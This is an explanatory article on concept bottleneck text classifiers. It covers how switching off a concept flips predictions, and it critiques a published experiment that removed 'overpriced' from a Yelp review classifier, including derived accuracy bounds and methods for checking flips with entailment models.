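# Removing a concept from a text classifier: how users edit predictions, how flipped predictions are judged, and where such edits fail

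## How a concept-based text classifier decides, and what switching off a concept does

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into a fixed set of classes, such as labeling restaurant reviews positive or negative, or filing news stories under sport, business or world affairs. The usual tool is a neural network, which turns the text into a long list of numbers (its representation) and computes the class from them. No single number in that list means anything to a person, so a restaurant owner cannot use them to find out why the network labeled a review negative. If she suspects that it did so for a bad reason, she has nothing she can adjust to correct it.

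A concept-based classifier first scores the text on a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "overpriced", "rude staff" or "generous portions", and then computes the class from those scores alone. A concept's score on a given text is called its activation. In most designs, a single linear layer, called the final layer, computes the class using one weight for each pair of concept and class. For each class, it multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The classifier predicts the class with the highest total.

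Researchers also call such a classifier a concept bottleneck model, because everything it uses about the text has to pass through the concept scores. The name comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which revived an older idea for images. The paper gives the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a program's help and wants to know whether the grade would change if the x-ray showed no bone spur. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to concept scores and f maps those scores to the grade. Because f uses only these scores, anyone can change one and see whether the grade changes. The bottleneck models did slightly better than an ordinary network on knee x-rays, but worse on photographs of 200 bird species, where the best bottleneck version named the wrong species 19.9 per cent of the time, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary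 network.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those that the sentences are true of, and the sentences are all those that are true of every object in the set. An activation is then the probability that a given object belongs to the set. Under this definition, an activation of 0.6 for "overpriced" means a 60 per cent chance that the review is one of those that call a place overpriced. This assumes that there is a settled set of such reviews. Many working classifiers do not meet the definition, because their activations are similarities or unbounded scores rather than probabilities.

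### Where the activations come from

Koh and colleagues trained g on images that people had already annotated with concepts, including 112 attributes for the birds. This is harder with text. An annotator may have to read a whole text to label one concept, as Tan, Cheng and colleagues note in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) adds that the useful concepts in text often depend on the task and the context, which makes them hard to list in advance. Much of the work on text since 2023 has therefore tried to avoid human annotation.

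*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes Text Bottleneck Models, an early method that uses a language model to score texts on each concept. Each concept has a name, a description, a question, the permitted answers, a guide for choosing among them and a number for each answer. For "build quality" in product reviews, the question is what the review says about the product's build quality. "Positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0. The language model answers the question for every text and copies out the snippet that supports its answer. A linear layer trained on the task's labels then weights the answers to make a prediction.

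The language model also proposes the concepts. The program starts with an empty list. In each round, it looks for training texts with similar concept scores that the current classifier gets badly wrong, and it prompts the language model for a new concept that would tell them apart. Ludan and colleagues give the example of a three-star review and a five-star review that both praise the food and the atmosphere. The three-star review complains about a short menu, so "menu variety" separates the pair. The program keeps a candidate only if it improves the classifier by a set amount on a random sample of 100 training texts, and it stops after 30 rounds.

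On 12 datasets, the resulting classifiers could rival a fine-tuned DeBERTa and a GPT-4 given only a few examples, but they fell short of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. These comparisons date from 2023, and the manual checks are more useful today. The language model scored most concepts in sentiment tasks accurately but had more trouble with concepts for detecting fake news. Some of the generated concepts were redundant, so switching one off leaves a near-duplicate on.

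Asking a language model about every concept in every text is expensive. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculate that one dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts would take 266,560,000 queries, and they train a concept layer on cheaper labels instead. Tan and colleagues train a layer of concepts such as food, ambiance and service on a mixture of human and ChatGPT labels. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) get their labels from a small language model, with no human labelling. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, work with only a handful of labelled texts and predict solely from the similarity between text and concept.

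### Four edits that are easy to confuse

"Removing a concept" can mean several things, and the literature's vocabulary does not help.

Koh and colleagues wanted users to be able to correct the program's mistakes on individual cases. If the radiologist sees that the program has scored an image artefact as a bone spur, she overwrites that value for that x-ray. The program processes the next patient's x-ray as before. This correction is called an intervention, and its usual aim is a more accurate prediction. Tan and colleagues let users do the same with reviews.

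Suppression, which Sun and colleagues call "concept unlearning", sets a concept's activation, or its weights in the final layer, to zero for every text. A user can suppress a concept even when its activations are correct. For example, a review may complain about prices, and the detector may correctly register the complaint, but the user has decided that it should not count. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2023) draws this contrast for image classifiers between an intervention, which corrects the prediction for a single input, and a global edit, which changes what the model does with all inputs.

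Concept erasure alters the representation from which the classifier computes its activations, so that a stated class of predictors (all linear ones, say) can no longer recover the concept. Suppression leaves the representation unchanged, so someone could still train a new detector for "overpriced" on it, and that detector would work as well as one trained before suppression.

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training documents from a model. If a customer asks a company to delete her reviews, for example, the company has to change its model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Suppressing the concept "overpriced", by contrast, deletes no documents, and the classifier keeps whatever it learned about rude staff from reviews that also complained about the bill.

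### When suppression flips a prediction

For a classifier with two classes and a linear final layer, a little algebra settles which predictions will change. Write a(c) for the activation of concept c on some text, and w(c, negative) and w(c, positive) for its two weights. The contribution of c to a class is its activation times its weight for that class, and the score of the class is the sum of all contributions plus the bias. Only the difference between the two scores matters for the prediction, so subtract one from the other:

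score(negative) − score(positive) = Σ v(c) · a(c) + β

Here v(c) is w(c, negative) − w(c, positive), and β is the difference between the two biases. The product v(c) · a(c) is the net contribution of c towards "negative". When the sum is above zero, the classifier predicts "negative", and the sum is the margin, which is the predicted class's lead over the other class.

Now suppress one concept, k. Its term drops out and every other term stays as it was:

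new difference = margin − v(k) · a(k)

The prediction flips when the new difference is below zero. So a text with a negative prediction flips if and only if

0 < margin < v(k) · a(k)

For a negative prediction to flip, the margin must be smaller than the suppressed concept's net contribution. If the two are equal, the classes tie and the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. The same rule applies to positive predictions, with the signs reversed.

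In the classifier of Sun and colleagues, activations cannot be negative, so suppressing a concept that counts toward "negative" can only remove negative predictions. Suppressing "overpriced", for example, will never turn a positive review negative. In a Text Bottleneck Model, scores can be positive or negative. A concept like "value for money" scores +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, so suppressing it pushes some predictions toward positive and others toward negative. The size of the effect is also limited. If v(k) is 5 and activations cannot exceed 1, suppressing the concept cannot flip a prediction with a margin above 5.

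Setting a concept's activation to zero has the same effect as deleting its weights in the final layer. The concept adds its weight times its activation, w · a(k), to each class score, and either edit makes that product zero. The predictions therefore agree on every text, for any number of classes, as long as the rest of the final layer stays fixed. If someone retrains the layer afterwards, the other weights change and the predictions may no longer match. Some programs subtract the average activation before they apply the weights. In those programs, zeroing the raw activation leaves a constant in each class score that deleting the weights would remove.

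Setting a concept to zero does not always mark it as absent. Some of Koh and colleagues' models pass log-odds to f instead of probabilities, so zero gives every input a probability of one half for the concept. In a Text Bottleneck Model, zero covers both reviews that never mention the concept and reviews that are unclear about it. With non-negative activations, zero is the lowest value, so suppressing a complaint such as "overpriced" treats every review as one without it. But the bias was fitted with the complaint included. If "overpriced" adds 0.5 to the average review's difference, suppressing it shifts the collection's average 0.5 towards "positive".

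The rule requires a linear final layer and no path that bypasses the concepts. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* notes that text classifiers of this family lose the readable link from concept to class when the final predictor is non-linear. A concept then no longer has the fixed net contribution that the inequality depends on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a hybrid version that adds a second predictor working directly on the representation, to recover accuracy when the concept list is insufficient. They warn that a concept's net effect may then differ from its visible weight.

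### Three invented reviews

Suppose a classifier has β = 0 and four concepts, with v = 5 for "overpriced", 4 for "rude staff", −4 for "amazing flavours" and −3 for "generous portions". It classifies three reviews.

Review A reads, "Wonderful curry, and the plate would feed two, but they charge far too much for a lunch." Review B adds one sentence to Review A, "And the waiter snapped at us when we asked for water." Review C reads, "Fifty minutes' wait and then the soup came cold. Nice bread, though."

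| Net contribution towards "negative" | Review A | Review B | Review C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Rude staff | 0 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0 |
| Amazing flavours | 0.3 × −4 = −1.2 | 0.3 × −4 = −1.2 | 0.1 × −4 = −0.4 |
| Generous portions | 0.2 × −3 = −0.6 | 0.2 × −3 = −0.6 | 0 |
| Negative minus positive, before | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Negative minus positive, after suppressing "overpriced" | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
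| Prediction after | positive | negative | positive |

When the classifier ignores price, its prediction for Review A flips, as the user intended. "Overpriced" contributed 3.0, more than the margin of 1.2, and the rest of the review is praise.

Review B keeps its label because its margin, 3.2, is larger than the net contribution of "overpriced", 3.0. A higher activation for "overpriced" would not change this, since it would raise the margin and the net contribution by the same amount. The margin left after suppression depends only on the other concepts, and here it is only 0.2. If the detector for "rude staff" had returned 0.44 instead of 0.5, the review would have flipped as well. If the classifier turns differences into probabilities with the standard logistic function, suppression lowers the probability of "negative" for Review B from 96 to 55 per cent, but a count of flipped predictions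 misses this change because the label stays the same.

Review C never mentions price, but the detector for "overpriced" still fires weakly, at 0.2. It may have learned from reviews in which slow service and high prices often appear together, so that its score also reflects general displeasure, an effect researchers call leakage. The classifier originally labeled the review negative, which was correct but for a wrong reason. Switching off "overpriced" changes the label to positive, though the reviewer waited fifty minutes for cold soup and the user only wanted prices ignored.

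An intervention would not have preserved the correct label for Review C. If the user sees that the review does not mention price and corrects the activation from 0.2 to 0, the difference again becomes −0.4 and the label is wrong. No concept on the list covers slow service or cold food, and the price detector's false activation had made up for that gap. For Review A, 0.6 was a fair reading of the text, so setting it to 0 expresses a policy that price should not count, rather than correcting an error.

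Koh and colleagues point out that an edit changes the model's estimate of a concept but not the world, and they would not expect meaningful results where the estimates are poor. Estimates for text can be quite poor. In the representative figures that Tan and colleagues give for restaurant reviews, a BERT-based classifier trained with their full method matched the concept labels about 71 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT had written some of those labels. That figure does not tell us how often cases like Review C occur, since many errors fall on texts with large margins or on concepts that nobody suppresses, but occasional misfires are normal for a concept detector. Reviews A and C both satisfy the inequality, so a person or another program has to look at the text to distinguish the flip the user wanted from the one she did not.

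### More classes, and instructions in words

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a separate margin over each rival. Suppressing a concept changes these margins by different amounts because the concept's weight differs from class to class. The prediction flips if the predicted class loses its lead over at least one rival, and the new winner need not be the old runner-up. For example, a news story might score 2.0 for business, 1.7 for technology and 1.5 for world affairs, with the concept "company earnings" contributing 1.0, 0.8 and 0 to those scores. Suppressing the concept leaves scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.5, so the prediction changes from business to world affairs, which had been third. A user therefore has to check which class a flipped text moved to, whereas with two classes there is only one possibility.

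*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user type sentences instead of editing numbers. It replaces the classifier's final layer with a language model whose weights stay frozen. The language model receives the names of the concepts detected in the input, some worked examples, a shortlist of candidate classes and, optionally, descriptions of the classes. It then writes a short analysis and an answer. The user can reply that a concept is wrong, add one that was not on the concept list, or give an instruction such as "ignore concepts about bird size during analysis".

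He and colleagues tested the system on nine image datasets, so how it behaves on reviews is unknown. It raised accuracy on bird photographs from 75.2 to 81.5 per cent over the concept bottleneck model it was built on, but brought no gain on images of white blood cells. The evidence on removing concepts is weaker. For the six datasets without concept labels, a second language model simulated the user, choosing one concept to emphasise, remove or add at each step. Within five steps, accuracy exceeded that of conventional models trained on all the data. But the simulated user had been given the correct class, which real users lack, and the accuracy results combine removals with the other two kinds of edit. The experiment shows that the system responds to edits in words, but not whether a user who asks it to ignore a concept gets a prediction unaffected by that concept. An inequality can't settle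 this either, because the language model has no fixed weight for "bird size" that anyone could set to zero.

The way the system shortlists candidate classes is another reason for doubt. A conventional linear classifier makes the shortlist from all the activations. When the user edits numbers, the system makes a new shortlist, but when she edits in words, He and colleagues' formula keeps the old one. If the size concepts have already kept the right species off the shortlist, an instruction to ignore size cannot bring it back.

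## The published case: removing "overpriced" from a classifier of Yelp reviews

Sun and colleagues suppressed two concepts, one at a time, in a classifier of Yelp reviews and counted the predictions that flipped. Their classifier, a concept bottleneck large language model (CB-LLM), has a linear final layer, so the arithmetic of margins and contributions holds exactly. The reviews come from Yelp Polarity, a standard dataset in which each review has one of two labels, negative for a low star rating and positive for a high one.

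Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) first described the case in a workshop paper, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*. A longer version with a fourth author appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The flip counts are the same in both papers, but some other figures differ.

### How CB-LLM scores a review

The concepts come from ChatGPT, which receives one prompt per class. The prompt for negative reviews starts with four examples that the authors wrote: "Overpriced", "Unappetizing food", "Unprofessional service" and "broken products". It also contains a list of twelve kinds of business, from food and hotels to medical care and parking, and a request for 100 more features of reviews with one or two stars. The prompt for positive reviews works the same way, with examples such as "Delicious food" and "Great value for the price".

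The final list for Yelp has 248 concepts, but the printed prompts would give only 208, or 104 per class. The same calculation matches the reported total for each of the study's other three datasets, so the authors probably asked for more concepts on Yelp than the printed prompt shows.

The two concepts the researchers later removed, "overpriced" and "unappetizing food", were among their own four examples. The case therefore does not show a user finding an objectionable concept in a machine-made list. A CB-LLM user can also switch off only concepts on the list, and *Concept Layers* (2025) names the method's reliance on an outside language model for concepts as one of its limitations.

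The next step scores every training review on every concept. A sentence-embedding model, which is a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turns each review x and each concept name c into such a list. Writing E for this model and k for the number of concepts, the scores are

S(x) = [E(c₁) · E(x), …, E(c_k) · E(x)]

Each entry is the dot product of two lists and is large when the review and the concept name are close in meaning. The model processes each review and each concept once, rather than every pair, and scored the Yelp reviews in 1.6 hours. When Sun and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to label concepts instead, 1,000 Yelp reviews took about eight hours.

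Closeness in meaning is a rough guide to whether a concept is present. A review that praises a café's low prices may score well on "overpriced", since both are about prices. To deal with such errors, Sun and colleagues added a step called Automatic Concept Correction, which uses the fact that each concept came from the prompt for one particular class. If y is the review's label, the corrected score for concept i is

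S′(x)ᵢ = S(x)ᵢ if S(x)ᵢ > 0 and concept i belongs to class y; otherwise 0

The review that praises low prices has a positive label, and "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so the correction correctly sets its score to zero. It also sets the score to zero for a four-star review that praises the food but calls the bill outrageous, even though that review complains about price. A one-star review of a locksmith who never turned up keeps any positive score it had for "overpriced", because the concept and the label are both negative. The correction uses only the label, not the text, so the training scores for "overpriced" reflect the star rating as well as price.

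The corrected scores then serve as targets for the concept layer. The base is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that turns a review into 768 numbers, and the concept layer turns those into 248 activations. Training looks for the settings θ₁ of RoBERTa and θ₂ of the concept layer that maximize the average similarity between activations and targets over the training set D:

max over θ₁, θ₂ of (1/|D|) Σ Sim( concept layer(RoBERTa(x; θ₁); θ₂), S′(x) )

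Sim is a variant of cosine similarity that cubes the entries first, so the largest scores count most. After training, the classifier no longer needs the embedding model or the label. It has to predict the corrected scores from the text alone, and because those scores depend on the label, it has to predict the label too.

The last step fits the final layer. Sun and colleagues first set negative activations to zero, because it is unclear whether a negative value for "overpriced" would mean that the review ignores price or that it calls the place cheap. With A⁺(x) for the remaining activations, W for the weights and b for the biases, they minimize

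(1/|D|) Σ CE( W A⁺(x) + b, y ) + λ R(W), where R(W) = α‖W‖₁ + (1 − α) ½‖W‖₂²

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the labels. R(W) penalizes large weights, and λ, set to 0.0007, controls the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty is on the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so each prediction depends on fewer concepts.

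On the Yelp test set, this classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.9806, against 0.9778 for an ordinary RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same labels. Without the label-based correction, it reaches only 0.9312. The corrected classifier's lead over the ordinary model is about 106 reviews in 38,000, and it is smaller still in Sun and colleagues' workshop paper, at 0.9805 against 0.9803. With GPT-2 as the base model, the ordinary classifier is slightly ahead, but with Gemma 2 the concept-based one leads by more than two points. On these figures, the concept layer reduces accuracy on Yelp little or not at all, so a user would have little reason to prefer a classifier she cannot edit.

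### Two edits and their counts

Sun and colleagues remove "overpriced" because people differ in what they consider too expensive, and because prices that seem outrageous in one town are normal in another. They expect the edit to make the classifier rely more on product quality, and they present this kind of removal as a way to make predictions fairer. In their conference slides, they refer to eliminating "subjective or biased features".

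After the edit, the classifier's predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. An entailment check then tested whether these reviews complained about prices. It used bart-large-mnli, a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. An appendix repeats the procedure with "unappetizing food".

| | "Overpriced" | "Unappetizing food" |
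|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flipped from negative to positive | 2,726 | 370 |
| Share of the 38,000 test reviews | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Flipped reviews that "strongly entail" the concept | 2,162 (79%) | 313 (85%) |
| Flipped reviews that do not | 564 | 57 |

The first edit flipped roughly one in seven negative predictions, so the share of all test reviews understates its effect. Only negative predictions could flip, and the Yelp test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so an accurate classifier labels about 19,000 of them negative.

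Sun and colleagues conclude from the 79 per cent that most of the flipped reviews had been classified as negative because of the presence of "overpriced". This conclusion combines two claims. The first is that the activation of "overpriced" decided the prediction, which is true of all 2,726 reviews because Sun and colleagues changed nothing else. The second is that the activation reflected something in the text. The entailment check helps only with this second claim. It supports the claim for 2,162 reviews, but how strongly depends on how reliable the check is and how many negative reviews mention high prices anyway. In the other 564, the detector for "overpriced" may have responded to a different complaint, as in the invented Review C, or the entailment model may have missed a complaint about price.

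The counts are also weak evidence of which concept matters more to Yelp reviewers. Removing "overpriced" flipped seven times as many reviews as removing "unappetizing food", but whether a review flips also depends on its margin. A review by someone who hated the food may include other complaints that keep the margin large, while a review that objects only to the price is closer to the boundary. Near-duplicates of "unappetizing food" may also have stayed active, which would have kept some reviews from flipping.

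The second edit, removing "unappetizing food", is harder to reconcile with the stated aim. If the point of removing "overpriced" was to make the classifier focus on product quality, it should keep concepts like "unappetizing food", since a restaurant's product is its food. The paper gives no reason for removing it. The edit does show that the mechanism works on another concept, even when there is no apparent reason to remove that concept.

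Neither paper measures fairness. If the worry is that the classifier penalizes restaurants for being in expensive cities, one could compare its predictions for similar restaurants in cheap and expensive cities, before and after the edit.

Another difficulty is that CB-LLM divides its concepts by class, so suppressing "overpriced" leaves in place "Great value for the price", which was among the examples for the positive class. Praise for low prices still helps a restaurant, but complaints about high prices no longer count against it. A user who thinks price judgements are too subjective to count would have to remove both concepts, along with others such as "hidden fees" and "excessive fees", which also appear in the classifier's explanations.

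### The lobster tails and the tacos

Sun and colleagues print one flipped review for each edit. The papers do not give the star rating of either.

The review for "overpriced" is about a Las Vegas restaurant. The writer was "not impressed" and "shocked by the prices", and guesses that the owners expect visitors to the city to have money to spend freely. The review ends with "loved the lobster tails besides the excessive amount of filling". The classifier initially labels the review negative. After "overpriced" is removed, the strongest concepts are "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes", and the prediction becomes positive.

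This example fits the paper's reasoning well, since the reviewer attributes the prices to the location. Apart from the prices, she describes a dish she loved, complains about its filling and says she was not impressed, which may refer to the prices or to the place as a whole. "Positive" is a defensible label for such a review, though "mixed" would be better if the classifier had that class.

The reasons behind the new label are less convincing. The review does not mention generous portions. The closest phrase is "excessive amount of filling", which is a complaint. If the detector picked up those words, it treated a complaint as praise, and the prediction was positive partly by mistake. An entailment check for "overpriced" cannot catch this. The review does complain about prices, so the flip would count as a success even if other concepts were detected wrongly.

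The review for "unappetizing food" is about a taco shop. The writer liked the "cool, clean" atmosphere but found the four tacos "fairly unremarkable". The chicken and the carne asada were the worst, and "very bland". The writer was disappointed and ends the review with "Probably won't return." After the edit, the classifier labels the review positive based on "Clean and inviting ambiance" and "Quiet and relaxing atmosphere", although the writer never says the shop was quiet.

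"Positive" is wrong as a description of what this customer thought of the shop. She went there for tacos, did not enjoy them and does not expect to go back. But the user asked for a prediction that ignores the bad food, and the rest of the review is mostly praise for the room. The difficult sentence is "Probably won't return", an overall verdict that she presumably reached because of the food. Someone who wants to know how she would have rated the shop if the tacos had been good should discount that sentence, but someone who wants to know what is in the review apart from its remarks about food should keep it, and would hesitate to call the result positive. Suppression is not designed to make either choice, and it leaves unchanged whatever influence the sentence has on the other 247 activations.

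A third review, which both papers print for another purpose, complains only about price. The customer calls the owners "money grubbing" because a $25 haircut now costs $32, and is taking his business elsewhere. Each paper lists the five concepts that contributed most to the negative prediction. The workshop paper lists "overpriced" fifth, after poor customer service, unattractive store layout, rude staff and hidden fees. The conference paper's list doesn't include "overpriced"; its five concepts are inefficient payment systems, excessive fees, excessive ads, low-quality materials and no valet service.

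Neither paper gives the size of these contributions or reports whether the haircut review flipped. In the workshop version, "overpriced" contributes the least of the top five concepts, so removing it takes away at most 20 per cent of their total. The review could easily stay negative because of fees, or because of a store layout that the customer never mentions. The edit removed enough of the price complaint in the lobster review to change the label, but in the haircut review it might leave most of the complaint in place under other concepts. It is also unclear which label would be right, because the haircut review expresses no opinion once price is ignored, and the classifier still has to choose one of its two classes.

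### What the edit did to accuracy

Sun and colleagues don't report accuracy after either edit, but their numbers are enough to put limits on it. If they edited the version with an accuracy of 0.9806, it made about 737 errors on the 38,000 reviews before the edit. Only the 2,726 flipped predictions changed, so the number of errors in the rest of the test set stayed the same.

A flipped review whose true label is negative was correct before the edit and is wrong after it. A flipped review whose true label is positive was wrong before and is now correct. If r of the flipped reviews have a positive label, then

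errors after = 737 − r + (2,726 − r) = 3,463 − 2r

The unknown r lies between 0 and 737, since the edit cannot correct more errors than the classifier made before it. If r is 0, the edited classifier makes 3,463 errors and its accuracy is 90.9 per cent. If r is 737, it makes 1,989 errors and its accuracy is 94.8 per cent. The edit therefore lowered accuracy by between 3.3 and 7.2 percentage points.

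The upper limit is generous because it assumes that every original error was a positive review labeled negative and that all of these flipped. If the errors were split evenly between the classes, correcting every positive review labeled negative would raise accuracy only to about 92.8 per cent.

The result depends on which version the authors edited, and they do not name it. The most likely one is the version with label-based correction, which they use for most of their other illustrations. The flip counts may come from the 2024 model. They are identical in the two papers, while the accuracies and the explanations for the haircut review changed, which suggests that the authors retrained the classifier but kept the old counts. If so, the limits for the versions with correction stay the same to one decimal place, but the limits for those without it become too wide to be useful.

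| Version assumed | Accuracy before | Errors before | Lowest accuracy after | Highest accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With correction (2025) | 98.06% | 737 | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| With correction (2024) | 98.05% | 741 | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| With correction and sparse final layer (2024) | 98.03% | 749 | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| Without correction (2025) | 93.12% | 2,614 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Without correction (2024) | 93.58% | 2,440 | 86.4% | 99.2% |

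The same calculation for "unappetizing food", again starting from 98.06 per cent, gives an accuracy between 97.1 and 99.0 per cent. With only 370 flips, it is unclear from these figures whether accuracy fell or rose.

Of the 2,726 reviews whose predictions flipped when "overpriced" was removed, at most 737 can have a positive label, so at least 1,989, or 73 per cent, came from customers who gave a low rating. At least 1,425 must have both a low rating and, according to the entailment check, a complaint about prices, because the two groups could not both fit within the 2,726 reviews with less overlap.

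The edit was meant for these reviews, so lower accuracy on them does not by itself mean it failed. If a customer loved her dinner but gave two stars because of the bill, her review is labeled negative, and a classifier that ignores price should predict positive. But the group may also include customers who found the place expensive and disliked the service, in words that the service detectors missed. A positive prediction for their reviews is wrong even if price is ignored, yet it lowers accuracy by the same amount as a positive prediction for the first customer's review.

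### Measurements that would have helped

Several of the missing figures would have taken little work to produce. The test labels were available, so measuring accuracy after the edit required only one more comparison of predictions with labels. That figure would have replaced the limits above with a single number, and a breakdown by class would have shown how many of the flips corrected an earlier mistake.

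The papers do not define "strongly entail". An inference model gives a probability for entailment, so the 79 per cent could change with the threshold used. It could also change with the wording of the statement tested, because the same model may well give different probabilities for the word "Overpriced" and the sentence "The customer thinks the prices are too high".

The authors report the check only for reviews that flipped. About 16,000 other reviews kept their negative predictions, and the papers don't show how many of those complain about prices. The figure for the flipped reviews would be good evidence that the edit picked out the right reviews if the share among the others were 20 per cent, but it would mean very little if that share were also near 79 per cent. In their workshop paper, Sun and colleagues reject using inference models to score all concepts on all training texts because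 there would be too many pairs to process, but scoring a single concept on the whole test set would involve only 38,000 pairs.

A control concept would have helped in a similar way. One could suppress an unrelated complaint, such as "unattractive store layout", and check what share of the resulting flips entail "overpriced". A high share there too would suggest that reviews near the boundary often mention prices, whichever concept one removes.

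Finally, no person judged the flips. The authors hired crowd workers to rate the classifier's concepts and explanations, and paid five cents a question to each of three workers. At that rate, asking one question about each of the 2,726 flipped reviews would have cost $409 before the platform's fees. Workers could have said whether a review complains about prices, which would have tested the entailment model, and whether it is otherwise favourable, which the entailment check does not address. The authors' project page repeats the lobster review and the argument about subjectivity and location, but adds no human evaluation of the flips.

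*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* argues that correcting single predictions does not fix a model that has learned shortcuts from biased data, and proposes that experts remove the undesired concepts and then retrain the model. Sun and colleagues do not retrain after the removal, which has the advantage that every flip comes from a single known change. However, the remaining weights were fitted alongside "overpriced" and are not adjusted for its absence. Refitting the final layer on the same star ratings would probably recover some accuracy, but those ratings reflect what customers thought of the prices, so the new fit could give more weight to "hidden fees" and "excessive fees" and restore some of the influence of price complaints.

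## How to count flipped predictions and judge whether they are right

Yelp's star ratings partly reflect what customers thought of the prices, so they are a poor test of a classifier that is supposed to ignore price. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced", accuracy measured against the star ratings fell by at least 3.3 points, but that drop cannot show whether the edit worked.

Users can't judge an edit by the number of flipped predictions alone, because subtracting a constant from every review's score for "negative" could flip 2,726 reviews without removing any concept. They also need to know which texts flipped and what those texts contain.

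### Sorting the flips

The user can sort the texts by whether their prediction flipped and whether they contain the concept. She should include only texts that could have flipped. For "overpriced", these are the roughly 19,000 reviews with a negative prediction.

| | Complains about price | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 2,162 | 564 | 2,726 |
| Kept its label | unknown | unknown | about 16,274 |

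Three measures follow from a complete table:

- The share of flips that contain the concept is 2,162 ÷ 2,726, or 79 per cent. It falls when the edit changes texts that have nothing to do with the concept.
- The share of concept-bearing texts that flip is 2,162 divided by the total of the first column. It measures how far the edit reaches.
- The lift is the share of flips that contain the concept, divided by the base rate, which is the share of all 19,000 reviews that contain it. A lift of 1 means that flipped reviews mention the concept no more often than negative reviews in general.

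Sun and colleagues report only the top row, so their figures aren't enough to calculate the lift. The table below fills in the missing row under two assumptions, neither based on data.

| | If 5,000 of the 19,000 complain about price | If 14,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flips that contain the concept | 79% | 79% |
| Base rate | 26% | 74% |
| Lift | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Share of reviews with the complaint that flip | 43% | 15% |
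| Share of reviews without it that flip | 4% | 11% |

If 5,000 reviews complain about price, the edit picked them out well, since a review with the complaint was almost eleven times as likely to flip as one without it. If 14,000 do, the same 79 per cent is close to what a random draw of negative reviews would give. The last two rows are worth reporting alongside the lift because the lift cannot go very high when the concept is common. With a base rate of 74 per cent, even an edit that flipped only reviews with the complaint would have a lift of 1.36.

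### Texts that contain the concept and do not flip

Some texts that contain the concept should keep their predicted label after the edit, so the share that flips should not be read as a score out of 100. For example, a customer who complains that the bill was too high may also have waited an hour for cold food, and her review should stay negative when price no longer counts.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, measured how often this happens with human readers. People rewrote restaurant reviews to remove one complaint, and others rated the texts. With ratings reduced to positive (1) or negative (0), removing a complaint about food raised the average by 0.49, compared with 0.20 for service, 0.18 for ambiance and 0.04 for noise. Some of these reviews were already positive despite the complaint and could not rise, so the share of negative reviews that changed may be higher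 than the averages suggest. Even so, a classifier that flipped every negative review with a complaint about noise would probably be ignoring much of the other content too.

### Using an entailment model to find the concept

Filling in the table for 19,000 reviews by hand is slow, so Sun and colleagues used an entailment model, bart-large-mnli. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To detect a concept, one uses the review as the premise and a sentence such as "The customer thinks the prices are too high" as the hypothesis. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of 38 models that classify texts without task-specific training, includes bart-large-mnli as the first widely used model of this type.

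The user has to choose a threshold above which a review counts as containing the concept. A high threshold misses mild complaints, while a low one includes reviews that barely touch on price. The count also depends on how "neither" is handled. A common method drops that answer and rescales the other two to sum to 1. Suppose a review about a rude waiter gets 0.20 for entailment, 0.75 for neither and 0.05 for contradiction. After rescaling, its entailment score is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 0.80, so it passes a threshold of 0.7 even though it never mentions price.

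Some kinds of review are likely to cause errors:

- Negation, as in "I wouldn't call it overpriced", where the key word appears but the meaning is reversed.
- Mentions without a complaint, as in "My brother found it expensive, but I'd pay it again" or "It used to be a rip-off until the new owners came".
- Long reviews, where a single clause about the bill sits among several hundred words on other matters. Checking each sentence separately helps with this, but it also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

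The entailment model and the classifier's own detector may also make the same mistake. If both respond to the word "cheap" in "cheap, wobbly chairs", the review's prediction flips and passes the check, so the error counts as a success.

An average score on a benchmark such as *BTZSC* does not give the error rate for one concept in one collection of reviews. For a rough comparison, Abraham and colleagues trained models on a similar task: deciding whether a short review is positive or negative about the food, service, ambiance or noise, or does not mention it. Their best model had a macro-F1 of 0.90, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. An entailment model that has seen no labelled examples of the concept would probably do worse.

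The user can measure the errors herself by labelling a few hundred reviews, and then correct for them. Let s be the share of true complaints that the model finds and f the share of other reviews that it wrongly accepts. If the true share of complaints is p, then

observed share = s · p + f · (1 − p), so p = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

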